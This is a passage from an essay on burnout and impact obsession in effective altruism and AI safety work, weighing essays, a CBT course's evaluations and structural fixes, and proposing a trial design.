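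Wise later wrote that she would make it clearer in her essay that people should put significant resources into improving the world. She had written the essay in response to one kind of extremism, and she worried that it might push people who give very little in the wrong direction.

Some readers doubted that the goals would stay separate. One had a goal of preventing suffering that had no upper limit, so he could make a convincing case for giving it every spare hour and pound. He could justify his other goals only as self-compassion, a practical necessity for pursuing the larger one. A yearly budget may help by making the question come up less often. Someone who asks of each of her 16 waking hours whether she could use it better will face the question about 5,800 times a year. But she still has to set the budget, and if she thinks lives depend on it, she may find even one decision a year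 very hard.

Another reader thought this advice was for unusually anxious people. This reader can skip a coffee, or give in and buy one, without dwelling on it. They pointed out that people who worry about morality write most of the advice about worrying. This is a good reason not to press Wise's solution on everyone.

Greenberg argues for rest on the assumption that the mission comes first. He told 80,000 Hours that even an athlete who cares only about winning at the Olympics doesn't strain her body to its limit every day, because she would get injured. She takes days off and trains in other ways. He thinks the same applies to people who are always on alert, since that state prepares the body for drastic action and harms it when it lasts for months.

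This argument may persuade people who would never rest for their own sake, but it also makes rest part of the job. The EA organiser who spent years in bed had treated films and dancing this way, and he stopped enjoying them. Unlike an athlete, a researcher has no coach, stopwatch or race date to help her judge whether rest has improved her work. She has to guess, and if she already feels guilty she will probably guess that she has rested too much. Greenberg is more convincing about why people should rest than about how they can enjoy it, which Wise's separate goals address better.

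### Dorothea Brooke

*In praise of unhistoric heroism*, by rosehadshar, recommends Dorothea Brooke, the heroine of George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, as an example for effective altruists. Dorothea dreams of relieving rural poverty, but her schemes come to nothing. She gives up her fortune to marry a man who goes into politics, and spends her life helping the people around her. An effective altruist described this life as a tragic failure, but rosehadshar disagrees. The post argues that effective altruists are far more likely to end up like Dorothea than like the researchers they envy, and should expect to die in obscurity with most of their projects forgotten.

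The essay says people should still check whether their projects worked, but should judge themselves by whether they really tried and did it with love. Its example is a friend called Eli, who said he would be happy to sweep the offices of the Centre for Effective Altruism if that were the most useful thing he could do. The essay describes him as sincere, but warns that most people would be lying to themselves if they said the same. The essay's standard is close to the opposite of Soares's ending, in which only results count. Someone who adopts it can fail to save the world without seeing themselves as a failure, which should make impact obsession less painful.

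One reader worried that this would make people underrate what ordinary donors can do. Saving a life through a malaria charity then cost roughly £2,500, so someone who earned £30,000 a year and gave away a tenth of it for 40 years would save about 48 people. This example also shows that people can do a great deal of good without any unusual talent or position.

Another reader thought that wanting to be a hero was ugly as well as unhealthy. A few health workers are in prison for making patients ill in order to rescue them. The reader saw a much milder form of the same mistake in EAs who are excited by the chance to save lives, even though it would be better if nobody needed their help. A person who can honestly say she would prefer AI to turn out safe without her, even if her career then looked pointless, probably cares more about the danger than about her part in preventing it.

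### What happened to people who took a course

Readers of these essays have only the text to help them change how they think. The guided programme with the most data is the CBT Lab, an online course run by Rethink Wellbeing, a Dutch nonprofit. It uses cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Groups of about five meet weekly with a volunteer who has had some training, and practise between sessions. Rethink Wellbeing asks participants in its winter 2026–27 course to commit four to five hours a week for 12 weeks.

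*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the standard course in 2023, 2024 and 2025, with 218 adults from the EA community. Some of the researchers are Rethink Wellbeing staff. After 12 weeks, average depression scores had fallen by about two points on a 24-point scale in each year. Productivity had risen by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations, and a combined measure of mental health problems had fallen by about half a standard deviation. The drop in anxiety was statistically clear only in 2025.

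The study had no untreated comparison group, which matters because people tend to sign up for help when they feel worse than usual. Suppose scores taken 12 weeks apart have a correlation of 0.7, and the people who sign up are one standard deviation worse than average. Without any course, we would expect them to be only 0.7 standard deviations worse than average 12 weeks later. That improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would account for more than half of the improvement the team measured.

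After the first course, Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for 2024. The trial it registered, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, let participants choose between versions of the course, and all of them got some version. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in results between the standard course and one with far less guidance. Participants attended 81% of their sessions in the standard course and 51% in the other. Perhaps the less guided course works nearly as well, or perhaps many people would have improved anyway. With 57 people in one group and 43 in the other, the study could also have missed a real difference. Both the researchers and Rethink Wellbeing say that the results don't show that the course caused the improvement.

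A member of staff has said that the course may increase productivity by four to eight hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists’ impact* explains the eight-hour figure for 2024. Participants reported working 2.7 hours more each week. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which Rethink Wellbeing converted into another 5.2 hours. So about two-thirds of the gain comes from participants rating their own work more highly. A course that makes perfectionists kinder to themselves could produce that change even if they got no more done than before.

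The figure also leaves out 11 of the 59 people who started, because eight dropped out and three didn't complete the later survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average falls to 6.4 hours. Rethink Wellbeing estimates that the gain is worth about $8,900 to $12,100 a year per person if it lasts a whole working year, but the surveys stopped after 16 weeks.

One reader asked whether advertising higher productivity might put pressure on people who already felt they should do more. A psychologist at Rethink Wellbeing replied that some EAs don't feel they deserve help for their own sake, so the promise of doing more good gets them to sign up, and that the course then addresses their belief that they must be productive to be worthy. This is Greenberg's argument again, used to recruit participants. It may well be good marketing, but participants can also tell from it which answer the organisers hope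 to see in the final survey.

A randomised trial in this community is feasible. *RCT results* describes one by the organisation Overcome, which offered four sessions of coaching to people who procrastinate badly. About a third of the 117 participants came through the EA Forum. Overcome made some wait four weeks, and those coached first ended the period procrastinating about 1.5 standard deviations less than those still waiting. The effect is surprisingly large, but Overcome was testing its own programme and participants knew whether they had been coached. Overcome followed up only the coached group a month later, so the trial can't show how long the benefit lasts. It also didn't measure whether people felt responsible for the fate of the world.

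### Changes that don't depend on self-knowledge

One effective altruist spent four years trying to talk friends out of measuring their worth by their impact. This helped some people, but the problem persisted, and they began to suspect that the social environment was causing it. They compared EA to a company with hundreds of staff and many times as many admirers. The admirers build their social lives around the company and judge one another by how useful they are to it, but it can hire hardly any of them. Telling them not to mind whether they get hired won't do much good.

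*EA is bad for mental health* also recommends changing the message, for example by including examples of people who live balanced lives in introductory material. It suggests paying three or four therapists to offer short treatments, and estimates that they could serve all highly engaged EAs. Four therapists who each saw 25 clients a week, with eight sessions per client, could treat about 600 people a year. That might be enough if one in eight of the 4,900 people CEA counts as substantially engaged wanted help. But people may not come, since a coach who had worked in the community for nearly five years had received only about a dozen enquiries from EAs outside conferences.

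Bene argues that support for individuals has to be repeated for every new person, whereas a structural problem can be fixed in one place. Longer contracts are the clearest example of a structural fix. A funder who can pay for 100 years of work could offer 400 three-month posts or 50 two-year ones. The two-year posts would spare people many applications, but 350 fewer people could find out whether they are good at the work. The funder could compromise by keeping some short posts for beginners and promising longer ones to those who do well.

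Managers could also stop rewarding overwork. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she had always thought she worked hard purely for impact, but on reflection part of her wanted to be admired, especially by her manager. Managers can change what they praise without changing anyone's beliefs about AI. Newcomers may have a false idea of what is normal. A CEA staff member said that most people they knew at EA organisations worked fairly standard hours and took holidays, while the most miserable people were the most visible online. Someone else replied that more than 45 hours a week was usual at several organisations. Publishing actual hours might therefore reassure some newcomers and warn others.

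Employers in other fields already take some responsibility for distressing work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) is about people who try to provoke AI models into harmful behaviour so that developers can fix it. This work can involve imagining violence and abuse all day. The paper looks at how actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators protect their mental health, and at what their organisations do to help.

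Friends outside the field can notice things that colleagues miss. A student organiser who spent the summer of 2026 among AI safety workers in Berkeley described a colleague who had picked up so many gestures and turns of phrase from the people around him that somebody could tell whom he was copying. The organiser planned interviews with people in the field, and where possible with their relatives, old friends and former colleagues, about how the work had affected those relationships. An old friend may think that AI is dangerous and still see that someone has become hard to talk to. People can also find such friends through hobbies. One person who commented on Wise's essay belongs to a folk dance community that has existed in much the same form since the 1970s. Its members help one another move house and expect to attend one another's funerals, whether or not they have had any impact.

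These changes might make people happier, but they won't stop someone who is convinced that she must break the rules to save humanity. Fixed rules against lying, theft and violence can help if other people enforce them. Otherwise, the person who most needs the rules decides whether they apply. Boards are supposed to enforce such rules, but they need real power to do it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but couldn't prevent his return.

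Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could be another check. An evaluator who doesn't share a company's sense of mission may find it easier to report a danger than an employee who thinks she is saving the world. But the check works only if the company can't veto the report. Evaluators from the same small field as the people they check may also make some of the same mistakes.

### If motivation and strain have the same cause

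The most serious objection to these approaches is that people may be anxious and dedicated for the same reason. One participant in the discussion of mental health in AI safety argued roughly that people change careers and work hard because they believe the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping, and that the same belief makes them anxious. Easing the anxiety by weakening the belief would then weaken the dedication too.

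The objection is strongest against treatments that make the danger seem smaller. A common CBT exercise is to weigh the evidence for and against a worrying thought. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who worry about AI, because they have usually weighed the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. But a therapist could instead use the exercise on a person's beliefs about her own responsibility. The thought "if I take Saturday off and we lose, that is partly my doing" probably won't hold up, even though "AI might kill everyone" may. Someone who gave up the belief about her own responsibility would still have almost as much reason to work, as the earlier example with made-up numbers showed. She might feel less driven, though, because people's motivation isn't always proportional to their reasons.

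*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than from overwork, because people are working on something that they don't expect to succeed and think they will die if it fails. This is one writer's impression, but if it is right, moving someone to a more promising project could make them both happier and more motivated without changing their view of the stakes. People with equally bleak views of AI would also feel very different depending on whether they think their own work can help.

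Rethink Wellbeing's results also count slightly against the objection. One in five participants in 2024 said the course had made them more committed to EA's ideas, and none said it had made them less committed. But people who lost interest may have dropped out, and people can be committed to ideas without being willing to work hard. The 2024 trial included a scale meant to measure people's will to do good, which might have been more informative, but it isn't among the three main outcomes Kuhlmeier and colleagues report.

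A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning people in AI safety to a course about the personal claim and self-worth, a general wellbeing course of the same length, or a waiting list. Before the course and for at least a year afterwards, researchers would ask participants the questions about the three claims and self-worth that existing surveys left out, and measure strain with standard questionnaires. Self-ratings wouldn't be enough to measure motivation, because someone who has become kinder to herself may rate the same work more highly. Colleagues who didn't know which group participants were in could judge their work, and researchers could record their hours, whether they took on dull but necessary tasks, and whether they stayed in the field.

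If people in the first group believed the personal claim less and felt less strain, but still believed in the stakes and worked as well as before, they would have stayed dedicated without the sense of a special role. If their work got worse as the strain eased, even among those who still believed in the stakes, the personal claim would have been helping them more than its critics think. If they believed less in the stakes, the course would have changed more than it was meant to.

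The trial would have to be large. It would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in strain of 0.3 standard deviations. Showing that motivation had not fallen by as much as 0.2 standard deviations would take nearly 400 in each, because the difference is smaller. The CBT Lab evaluation included 218 people over three years, so several organisations would have to recruit together.
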